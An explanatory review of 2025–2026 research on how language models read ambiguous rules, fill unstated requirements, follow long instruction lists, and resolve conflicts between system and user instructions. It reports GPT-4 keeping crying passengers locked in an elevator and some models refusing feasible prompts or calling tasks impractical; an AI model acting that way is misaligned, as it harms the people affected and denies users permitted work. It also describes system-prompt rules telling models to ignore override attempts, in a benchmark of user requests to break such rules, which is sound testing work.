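A measure from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, makes the distinction exact by applying the law of total variance to raters instead of wordings. Suppose several raters decide whether a rule permits a given action, and rater *k* would say yes with probability x_k. With x̄ as the average of these probabilities, the ambiguity of the rule in that case is

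d = 4x̄(1 − x̄) = average of 4x_k(1 − x_k) + 4 × variance of the x_k

The score runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if every rater has a 0.5 probability of saying yes, and all of the score then comes from indecision within raters. It is also 1 if half the raters always say yes and the other half always say no, but then all of the score comes from differences between raters. When the raters are models, the within-rater part corresponds to run-to-run variation and the between-rater part to differences between models.

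He and colleagues' panel can only show disagreement between models, not variation within a single model, because each judge used greedy decoding and gave one verdict per conversation. Five models might disagree about how a rule applies even if each one applies it consistently.

The judges were also assessing someone else's response rather than acting on a rule themselves. A model might assess refunds consistently but handle them inconsistently, for example because it asks different questions first. The paper's one example of conduct is a 2024 dialogue in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids letting humans come to harm. With a deadly virus spreading outside, GPT-4 chose to keep two passengers locked in the elevator. It did not change its decision when the researchers added that 16 hours had passed and one passenger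 was crying. The dialogue shows how broadly a model can interpret a word like "harm", but one conversation is not enough to measure how much a model's behavior varies.

### Prescribing how to read a rule

Judges also face ambiguous laws, and they have developed principles for interpreting them. He et al. turned 12 of these principles into prompts. A "narrow" strategy instructs the model to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, while a "broad" one instructs it to consider what problem the rule was meant to solve. The other ten are more specific, such as treating a list as complete or giving every word some effect.

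The narrow strategy favors denying a refund for the headphones because the customer has used them. The broad strategy might favor a refund if the clause is meant to ensure that the shop can resell returned items.

The researchers tested the strategies on the five rules that had divided the panel most, using 5,000 conversations. The best strategy for each rule reduced the average entropy of the five verdicts by 0.14 to 0.26 bits. For the equality rule, entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.55 bits. But no strategy brought any of the five rules below 0.40 bits, so a good deal of disagreement remained.

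No single strategy worked best for every rule. Treating lists as complete helped most with the equality rule, while giving effect to every word helped most with the rule about humanity's benefit. Two strategies slightly increased disagreement on a rule about flexibility and human control, in one case from 0.64 to 0.67 bits.

Limiting the permitted strategies can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can't, since fewer readings remain. Entropy depends on whether the remaining readings agree on the case. If 10 of 12 readings permit an action and 2 forbid it, the entropy is 0.65 bits, but if only one reading of each kind remains, it rises to 1 bit.

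When the instructions didn't specify a strategy, all five models tended to favor the broad one in cases where the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts. This tendency was stronger in some models than in others, and most models favored the narrow reading on a few rules. A writer who wants a narrow reading may therefore have to ask for it.

### Rewriting rules to reduce disagreement

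He and colleagues also changed the rules themselves. They chose the five rules on which Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts varied most across the 12 strategies and had a smaller Qwen model rewrite them in two ways.

In the simpler method, the researchers gave the smaller model a rule and three conversations that had caused disagreement, and the model proposed ten new versions of the rule. The researchers kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the improvement fell below 0.01 bits.

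The other method trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The reward for a rewritten rule was

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original text

The second term is meant to keep the rule from drifting, but it is weak. When training focused on one rule, the conversations all had an entropy of at least 0.9 bits under the original wording. Leaving the rule unchanged therefore scored at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28, while a completely different rule that caused no disagreement would have scored 0.8.

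The researchers therefore asked seven people whether each rewrite had substantially changed the rule's meaning. The simpler method did badly. It turned the rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety, evidently because of the examples it was given. Reinforcement learning usually preserved the meaning better.

These are the versions with the lowest entropy that a majority of the annotators accepted, tested on 5,000 new conversations:

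| Original: "Your response must..." | Rewritten: "Your response must..." | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and related rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
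| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions are large, but the first three rewrites achieve them partly by requiring less of the model. Help with a spreadsheet doesn't obviously discourage torture, so different strategies reach different verdicts when the rule says "discourage". The same help plainly doesn't condone torture, so all the strategies agree when the rule only forbids condoning it. Whoever wrote the rule may have wanted only that, but a developer who wanted the model to speak out against cruelty would have lost that requirement. He et al. acknowledge that a duty to oppose and a ban on endorsing are different rules.

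Verdicts on a rule can have low entropy because the rule is clear or because almost any response satisfies it. For example, verdicts on a rule that every response must contain at least one word would have zero entropy. He and colleagues report the entropy of the verdicts but not how many responses passed before and after the rewrite, so it's hard to tell how much of each reduction comes from the rules being easier to satisfy.

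The same Qwen judge also supplied the training signal and the final test. The new wording might not be as clear to other models, particularly since two of these five rules, on torture and on freedom of thought, had caused little disagreement among the five models before the rewording.

### Reasons to leave a term open

Some vagueness is deliberate. A writer can't foresee every case, and a broad term can cover situations that a precise one would miss or get wrong. Unlike a list of 40 forbidden signs of wear, "unused" also applies to products the shop doesn't sell yet. Broad terms also leave room for judgment in unusual cases, and in politics they may let people who disagree about details support the same text.

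Dong and colleagues tested the political argument and found no support for it. In four online consultations about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous proposals did not win more agreement from both main opinion groups. In a British experiment on group deliberation, ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings, while the number of people who disagreed hardly changed. These results are correlational and rely on ambiguity scores from simulated raters. Dong and colleagues checked those scores against human disagreement in only one domain, where the match was moderate (a rank correlation of 0.48). The results also don't address the argument about unforeseen cases.

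He and colleagues agree that broad standards can suit an uncertain future better than rigid rules, and they don't want to eliminate ambiguity. But they argue that open terms work in law because institutions limit how people interpret them. Courts follow precedent, higher courts correct lower ones, and agencies issue detailed regulations under vague statutes. Training a model on a list of principles involves no comparable limits, so the same vagueness is riskier there. Borkakoty and colleagues make a similar point about shops, where human staff can rely on past decisions, audits and supervisors.

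The reply is persuasive about the risk, but it doesn't show that consistency is the right goal. As He and colleagues concede, their rewriting method can't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the journal issue that published the study, lists as an open question how to refine rules without settling for consistency alone.

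An instruction can also leave a term undefined and specify only what happens in doubtful cases. The shop could do this with "unused" by having its assistant pass every opened item worth more than $100 to a human. For those items, the outcome would no longer depend on how the model interprets the word, and the staff's decisions could later serve as precedents. None of these studies tested such a rule, and it would take staff time. The condition for passing a case on must also be clear, which "escalate serious cases" is not.

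## Missing requirements and too many requirements

A clearly worded rule can still leave out something the writer cares about. Suppose the shop's prompt says when the assistant should refund an order, but not that it should tell the customer how long the money takes to arrive. This is called underspecification, and it lets the model behave in several inconsistent ways. Writing down every requirement would fill these gaps, but long lists of requirements cause other failures.

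### How a model fills a gap

When a prompt leaves something unspecified, the model still has to produce an answer, so it does whatever its probabilities favor. Those probabilities come largely from training. After learning to predict text, a chat model is trained further with rewards for answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters liked answers that open with a summary, the model will tend to open with one even when nobody asked for it, a habit called a default.

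Defaults can change because the rest of the prompt also affects the model's output. If the shop adds a line saying "keep replies short", the assistant may stop mentioning the delay, even though the new line has nothing to do with refunds. A new version of the model may also have different defaults because it was trained differently. Stating the requirement gives some protection against both kinds of change, since the instruction directly makes the behavior more likely in every conversation.

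### Sixty requirements, stated and omitted

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models' default behavior substitutes for instructions. They assembled 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For example, travel advice should mention visa rules, and product descriptions should avoid special characters. The requirements came from published prompts, a model's predictions of what could go wrong, and mistakes in actual answers.

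Each of the 20 prompts included 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in 10 prompts and was missing from the other 10. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 answered 100 test inputs under each prompt. A short program or a judge model checked the answers against all 20 requirements, including those the prompt omitted. A human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of about 1,100 verdicts.

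On average, the models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt omitted it. But in 41.1% of cases they met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Met at least 98% of the time when omitted |
|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
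| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from published prompts | 65.2% |
| Found by looking at models' mistakes | 21.5% |

Developers seem to spend much of their prompts asking for things models already do. They also rarely write down conditional requirements, which models are worst at guessing. These made up only 14.3% of the requirements taken from published prompts. The 22.9% figure for conditional requirements is probably too high, because the judge counted a requirement as met whenever its condition didn't apply.

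The overall figure of 41.1% depends on the mix of requirements tested, because those found by looking at mistakes were bound to be hard to guess. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the share was 25.1%.

The stability results matter more for instruction design. When prompts omitted a requirement, the rate at which a model met it varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements. The prompts for a task differed in which other requirements they contained, so this figure directly measures how much the surrounding text changes the model's default behavior. After Yang and colleagues removed every requirement that seemed to conflict with another, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for omitted ones.

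Chance explains only part of the average difference of 8.9 points. Each rate is based on 100 answers, so the rate for a requirement that a model meets half the time will vary by up to 5 points between prompts by chance, and for one that it meets 99% of the time by only about 1 point.

The study shows that whether a model meets an omitted requirement depends on the rest of the prompt. Because the researchers collected only one answer for each prompt and input, the study doesn't show whether omitting requirements also makes repeated runs less consistent.

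### After a model update

Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 to test how model updates affect adherence to requirements. Adherence usually changed little or improved after an update, but it got worse in 22.9% of cases. Adherence to 5.9% of omitted requirements fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated requirements. The ratio was similar in the two further tasks (4.3% against 2.3%).

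Some of the drops came from updates that a developer might not have noticed. The second version of GPT-4o, released less than three months after the first, was 48% less likely to write product descriptions that a reader can skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

Such a drop is hard to spot by reading a few answers. If a requirement matters for a share *r* of inputs, the model breaks it in a share *v* of those, and a reviewer notices a share *d* of the violations, then the number of answers the reviewer must read to catch at least one violation with 95% probability is

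N = log(0.05) / log(1 − r × v × d)

Suppose a visa rule matters for 20% of trips and the model breaks it on half of those. A reviewer who never misses a violation must read 29 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one, and a reviewer who notices only half of them must read 59. Few developers read that many answers after each prompt change, which may be why conditional requirements so often stay unwritten.

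### When the prompt states everything

In the same study, Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer states every requirement in the prompt. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 prompts with 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it in 98.7% of answers on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

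Compliance fell only slightly for most requirements, but it fell by more than 5 points for 37.5% of them, and a few saw much larger drops. Llama mentioned transport options 63.9 points less often, and GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points. Some requirements conflict, as when a model has to keep an explanation simple and also describe every library the code depends on. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses without an obvious conflict to the models' limited ability to follow long lists. Lack of space may be another cause, at least for the analogies, because the code task capped explanations at 500 words and also required a summary, a step-by-step account, edge cases, side effects and many other details.

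An average of 85% sounds tolerable until someone needs all 19 requirements to hold in the same answer. If every requirement had the same rate and failures were independent, the shares of fully compliant answers would be

0.987¹⁹ = 0.78 and 0.850¹⁹ = 0.05

so a fall of 14 points in the average would turn a prompt that usually works into one that almost never does.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The rates clearly differ. If one requirement holds in 17% of answers and the other 18 average 89%, the overall average is still 85%, but the product of the rates falls from 5% to 2%. Failures may also depend on each other. If the same 15% of answers break every requirement, the other 85% are perfect. But if meeting some requirements leaves too little space for others, every answer could break two or three, and none would be perfect. Yang and colleagues report only averages, which are compatible with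 any share of perfect answers from 0% to 85%.

### Do failures occur independently?

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, checked the multiplication directly. They gave models writing tasks with up to ten compatible instructions that a program can verify, such as including a keyword or using bullet points. They avoided a judge model because it was too lenient. On prompts with five instructions, a GPT-4o judge passed 82% of answers, although only 57% met all five.

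They then tried to predict how often a model would follow all the instructions at once. For ten instructions, multiplying the success rates of each instruction tested alone gave predictions that were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead multiplied the rates measured with all ten instructions present, the error was only 2 points, so independence was a fair approximation for these simple, compatible instructions. The main problem with the 78% figure above is therefore probably that it uses rates measured in isolation. In a companion test with programming tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines within a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others.

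*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions, including one to write valid JSON, a rigid data format. The model wrote valid JSON, and that one choice caused it to break four other instructions, including one that called for a heading and one that required lowercase letters throughout.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. The constraints in each prompt could all be satisfied together. Failing one constraint was only weakly correlated with failing another in the same answer (average correlation 0.067), except when both depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

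From this, Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the success rates for individual constraints can be multiplied. The pooled results don't fit that rule. With eight constraints, the models satisfied each one about 41% of the time, which would give 0.41⁸, or less than 0.1%, for all eight, but the actual figure was 5.7%. One reason is that the average mixes a few strong models, which produce most of the perfect answers, with many weak ones. Another is that some answers fail as a whole. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, for instance, refused to attempt about half of the feasible prompts they failed. A tester who needs the joint rate should therefore count fully compliant answers, which takes no extra work once the individual checks exist.

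Vasileva also ran one of the few experiments that show whether overload makes behavior erratic from run to run. Three models got five attempts at each prompt, and a prompt counted as solved if any attempt satisfied every constraint. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success, the extra ones would have raised the success rate by 51 to 54 points at the most favorable number of constraints. They raised it by 22 to 24 points. The five answers were almost always worded differently, but the models tended to fail the same prompts again. An overloaded prompt can therefore have a low adherence rate and fairly high self-agreement, and running it again often won't help.

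### Has the limit moved?

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 prescribed words. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when given all 500.

That limit is now much higher. In May 2026 Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, reran the test. Its report, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, found that current models included all 500 words, so Arize had to build a list of 10,000 to find the new limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000, though it dipped at 4,000. The models also failed in new ways at these lengths. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request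 was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up its whole output allowance on reasoning and write little or no report.

Arize concludes that developers can now write prompts with thousands of instructions. The evidence for that is thin, because the instructions were to include particular words, which is about the easiest kind of requirement. A model can put a word anywhere, and nothing it writes later can undo that. An exact number of paragraphs depends on the whole answer. In Vasileva's data, models avoided a forbidden word in 98% of answers when that was the only constraint and in 90% on average across all prompt sizes. For an exact paragraph count, the figures were 100% and 40%. GPT-5.5 could include thousands of words, but it satisfied all the constraints in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Of the 15 models, 12 fell below half at three or fewer constraints.

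Those constraints are hard, and some are closer to puzzles than to anything a shop would ask for, such as a sentence that correctly states its own length. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used more ordinary ones. Models wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five were always present, including a word-count range, a number of paragraphs and a prescribed closing sentence. All the others required or banned particular words. These are the shares of essays that followed every rule, with 160 essays behind each figure:

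| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

Each rule became harder to follow as more were added, even though the added rules were of the easier kind. If 40 rules were no harder than four separate sets of ten, Sonnet 5 would have followed them all in 0.938⁴, or 77%, of its essays, but it did so in only 24%. The word limit may be partly responsible, since a short essay has limited room for required words.

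Anand and Chattaraj report even steeper losses on mixed instructions. Given 20 instructions at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them and GPT-5-mini 20%. But they drew the 20 at random from a pool of 22 without removing contradictions. The pool contained both "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and a random draw of 20 would include both 82% of the time. No model could therefore have avoided all of the loss.

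A model's ranking also depends on settings unrelated to how well it follows instructions. When Vasileva raised the output limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, it rose from tenth to second place among the 15 models. Under the lower limit, its reasoning had used up tokens it needed for the answer.

The limit on simple, separate items has risen from hundreds to thousands in a year, but in mid-2026 models still rarely followed every rule in a mixed list of 40. None of these tests covers the models released since then. For the shop, the kind of requirement matters more than the number. The assistant can probably handle thirty facts about delivery times without harm, but thirty rules about what each reply must contain and how long it may be would probably cause problems.

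### Choosing what to state

If models already meet some requirements by default, and each additional line makes the others harder to follow, then a prompt may work better with lines removed. Yang and colleagues built an optimizer to find out which ones. It treats each requirement as a switch, so that a prompt is a list of choices

r = (r₁, r₂, …, r_n)

where r_i is 1 if the prompt states requirement *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The score f(r) is the average adherence to all the requirements, including those the prompt omits. A requirement that the model meets anyway therefore costs nothing to leave out.

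With 19 requirements there are 524,288 possible prompts, and the optimizer could try only nine. It uses a standard search method that divides the prompts tried so far into a better and a worse group, then proposes new combinations of requirements that resemble the better group.

The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.3, starting from prompts with 19 requirements. It removed 53% of the requirements on average, including 77% of those about format, and roughly halved the prompts' length. Average adherence rose from 83.5% to 92.2% for product descriptions, but only from 75.4% to 77.3% for code explanations and from 80.3% to 81.0% for travel advice.

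They also adapted an existing optimizer to use a separate score for each requirement. This optimizer rewrites the prompt instead of selecting lines. The adapted version raised adherence by 5.8 points on average, mostly by grouping related requirements and merging those that overlapped. The separate scores may matter less than this suggests, because on the code task the original optimizer came within 0.2 points of the adapted version when it had the same budget.

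Rewriting a long list of instructions seems to help weaker models most. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn lists of 8 to 20 instructions into organized checklists, with a note on priority wherever two conflicted. With the checklists, the share of instructions followed rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not change reliably for Sonnet 4.6.

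Removing requirements from a prompt can make the model's behavior less stable. Performance on omitted requirements was almost twice as likely to drop sharply after a model update as performance on stated ones. A prompt the optimizer has shortened for one version may therefore work badly with the next, so Yang and colleagues recommend that developers keep checking the full list of requirements, including those not in the prompt.

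The optimizer also maximizes an average that gives a warning about visas no more weight than an enthusiastic tone. A writer could address this by fixing r_i at 1 for every requirement whose failure would have serious consequences and letting the search decide the rest. For example, the shop might always state that refunds above a certain sum need human approval, even if the assistant already seems to behave that way, and save space by deleting the request for a polite greeting.

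### Requirements that arrive over several turns

Even a complete system prompt lacks details that only the customer can provide, and customers seldom give them all in their first message. A customer might say that a parcel is missing, then that it was a gift, then that they have moved house. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when a model gets the same information in pieces instead of all at once.

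The researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into parts. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. One was a school arithmetic problem about how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs ready if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long the boy will need to get ready, then gives the other details in later turns, at most one per turn. As a control, the researchers also put all the parts into a single message as a list.

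Fifteen models ran each version ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces than when the model got the original instruction. With the list, they were only 5% lower, so the rewording didn't cause the larger drop. The scoring was also lenient toward the longer conversations, which ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

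To separate ability from unreliability, Laban and Hayashi compare the best and worst of the ten runs. With P₉₀ and P₁₀ as the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on one instruction,

aptitude = P₉₀

unreliability = P₉₀ − P₁₀

When information arrived in pieces over a multi-turn conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability, the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction, rose by 112%. That gap averaged about 50 points. Models that were very steady with complete instructions became about as unreliable as the weaker ones, and the two reasoning models tested did no better.

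These definitions make the split between aptitude and unreliability look cleaner than it is. Four of the six tasks score an answer as either 0 or 100. If a model solves such a task in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it succeeds in only three, its 90th percentile is still 100 and its 10th is 0, so its aptitude is unchanged but its unreliability is 100. The finding that runs differ much more is sound, but the claim that ability hardly suffers depends on counting a model as able when it succeeds in only a few runs out of ten.

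Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, GPT-4o mini, which chose the order of the parts and reworded them in each conversation. To check this, the researchers set the temperature of both the simulated user and the tested model to zero. Unreliability in the split conversations stayed at around 30 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, compared with 3 and 7 points when the models got the complete instruction at temperature zero. Small early differences have more opportunity to grow over several turns.

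Laban and Hayashi trace much of the problem to models answering too soon. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting snowballs answers as if none melt, then builds on that answer instead of starting again when it gets the missing fact. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between. Two turns were enough to cause the problem. It didn't appear in a translation task where each turn added new sentences, since nothing in a later turn made the earlier translations wrong.

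Repeating the information helped, but not completely. On four of the tasks, the average scores were:

| How the model got the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All parts as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One part per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One part per turn, with all earlier parts repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One part per turn, then all parts repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

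In the last row, the final message contained everything that the list did, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The difference must come from the earlier conversation, which still contained the model's own wrong answers. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to collect what they have said and start a new conversation with it. An operator could do something similar in software by gathering the facts of a complaint before passing them to the model in one fresh message.

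All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed. The researchers also deliberately gave the models no hint that more information was coming. A developer can put that hint in the system prompt, for example by telling the refund assistant to ask for the order number, the delivery address and the reason for the complaint before it proposes anything. This adds a requirement, but the model no longer has to guess those facts.

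## Conflicting instructions and unclear priority

The requirements in a prompt can each be clear and still conflict. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to refund all faulty products and also never to refund an order after 30 days. If a customer's kettle fails on day 32, granting the refund breaks one rule and refusing it breaks the other, and the prompt doesn't include a rule for choosing between them.

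Instructions from different people can also conflict. The shop, as the developer, may require replies in English, while a customer, as the user, asks for Spanish. Text that isn't an instruction can also make a model less likely to follow one. If the prompt limits replies to under 50 words but the assistant's last ten replies were each 200 words long, another long reply becomes more likely, because a model trained to predict text has learned to continue patterns.

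### The order of authority

When people's instructions conflict, model developers' standard approach is to rank the sources and have the model follow the higher one. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) calls this ranking an instruction hierarchy, and the system prompt usually ranks above the user's messages. OpenAI's version is the "chain of command". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The customer who asks for Spanish should therefore get a reply in English that still deals with the complaint.

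Models have to learn this ranking because the system prompt and the user's message reach them as tokens in the same input. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user prompts in the training data for *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* so that they conflicted with the system prompt. The model should prioritize the system prompt in those cases and follow both prompts in the rest. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) argues that training sets neglect conflicts between whole tasks. For example, if the system prompt says to translate every message and the user writes "tell me a joke", the model should translate that sentence instead of obeying it.

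### How well models keep to the order

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios in which a user asks for something the system prompt rules out. It also included 299 controls with the same kind of system prompt rule but a request compatible with it. Each model attempted every scenario and control five times. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of the conflicts and passed 96.6% of the controls.

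That gap is a difference in adherence, but adherence also limits how much runs can vary. If the average pass rate is *a*, two independent runs can get different verdicts on at most 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the scenarios. This limit is 26% with a conflict, about four times the 7% limit without one.

A model's score varies less between runs when it fails on the same scenarios each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 91.3% on the conflict scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. If every scenario had carried the same risk of failure, the standard deviation would have been at least 1.3 points, so the model must have failed mostly on the same scenarios each time. Kimi K2.5 averaged 79.8% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, close to the minimum of 1.8 from the same calculation, so more of its failures probably changed from run to run. Both standard deviations are rough estimates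 because they come from only five runs.

How often models followed the system prompt depended heavily on the kind of rule. They stayed within permitted topics and attitudes in 93.8% of conflicts and obeyed a ban on one particular tool (a function such as an order lookup) in 89.5%, but they obeyed a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. Models followed their rules slightly less often when the user's request was indirect, as when the user asks for a couple of examples and the system prompt forbids the word "example". Grok 4.20's adherence fell from 96.3% with open requests to 86.3% with indirect ones.

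When a model follows the system prompt over a conflicting user message, it may be because the system prompt has higher priority, because it comes first, or because its rule is easier to follow. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using 41 pairs of incompatible rules about format and style, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. Given a single rule, all eight models they tested followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one rule and the user's message contained the opposite rule, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

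The researchers then put both rules in the user's message and calculated

authority effect = adherence to the system prompt's rule − adherence to the same rule with both in the user's message

Gemma 4 31B followed a rule more often when it came from the system prompt, by 45 points, so it clearly treated the system prompt as a sign of authority. Two other models showed the same effect at about 20 points, and two showed almost none. One of those two, Gemma 3 27B, uses a chat format that merges the system prompt into the user's message, so nothing in the format marks the system prompt as higher-ranking. The remaining three models followed a rule less often when it came from the system prompt, by 15, 26 and 29 points.

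Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, but its choices were fairly predictable. A simple classifier could predict which side would win with 80% accuracy from the pair of rules, their placement and the style of the two messages. A classifier that read the model's internal activations just before it began to answer reached 97%. For this model, the particular conflict largely determined the outcome before it wrote the first word. Balp-Straffon and colleagues varied the tasks and phrasing but didn't report running identical prompts more than once, so the outcome in close cases might still change from run to run.

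Using a model to score responses adds its own errors. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models often rank a response higher when it obeys the user and breaks the system prompt. On a set of short prompts with frequent conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A tester who uses a judge to decide whether the assistant respected the shop's rules should first tell the judge whose instructions take priority, then check its verdicts on a few known conflicts.

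### Stating in advance which rule wins

McCauley and colleagues also tested whether a firmer system prompt helps. They wrote three versions of the rule for each of 99 scenarios and paired all three with the same open request to break it. The first version only stated the rule. The second added clauses that closed loopholes, such as encoded answers, and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third also specified a refusal for the model to give.

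| System prompt | Mean of 32 models | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen 3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 78.3% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 33.1% |
| Rule and "ignore overrides" | 93.2% | 96.0% | 88.6% | 70.6% |
| Both, with a scripted refusal | 85.0% | 68.6% | 41.1% | 82.0% |

The second version provides the best available evidence that stating priority explicitly works, although the other added clauses may have contributed. The drop in the last row partly reflects the scoring, because a response passed only if it both kept the rule and gave the prescribed refusal. DeepSeek may have kept the rule as often as before but refused in its own words.

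Results also varied somewhat less between runs with the second version. The standard deviation fell for 8 of the 12 models that the paper reports in detail and rose for 4. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 98.8% with no measurable variation. High scores explain some of this, since a model that almost always succeeds has little room to vary.

These priority rules protect a system prompt against a user's conflicting instructions. They don't help in the kettle example, where both instructions come from the shop and have the same rank. The prompt's writer has to resolve that conflict, for example by adding that the 30-day limit doesn't apply to faults. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) offers developers a numerical conflict score for the instructions in a prompt, which might help them find such conflicts before customers encounter them.

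*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses three versions of a priority rule, each more detailed than the last. The vague version tells the model to follow the highest-priority instructions without specifying which those are. The explicit version ranks system, developer and user instructions. The third adds a fallback, such as asking for clarification, for conflicts that the ranking can't settle.

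The title gives the study's main result. Response bias is a general readiness to refuse, while discriminability is the ability to tell which requests call for a refusal. A priority rule could therefore raise adherence in conflicts just by making the assistant refuse more requests of every kind. Testers could detect this only with controls that contain no conflict, like those in *IH-Benchmark*.

### When a specification contradicts itself

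The more principles a document contains, the more pairs of them can conflict, and its writers can't check every pair by hand. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) then wrote user requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair.

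The first drafts were often too mild to force a choice, so the models also wrote two versions of each in which the user already leans toward one of the values. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph saying that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. An assistant can either do the task as asked or protect the business from a false promise. After removing refusals and incomplete drafts, the researchers had over 410,000 requests.

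Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then matched each model's answer to a point on that range. With r_i as the score of model *i* on value *v*, the disagreement on request *x* is

D(x) = max over both values *v* of SD(r₁, …, r₁₂)

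where SD is the standard deviation. The researchers counted disagreement as high from 1.5 upward. If six models score 5 and the other six score 2, D is exactly 1.5. A single dissenter among twelve can reach the threshold only from the opposite end of the scale. Among 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

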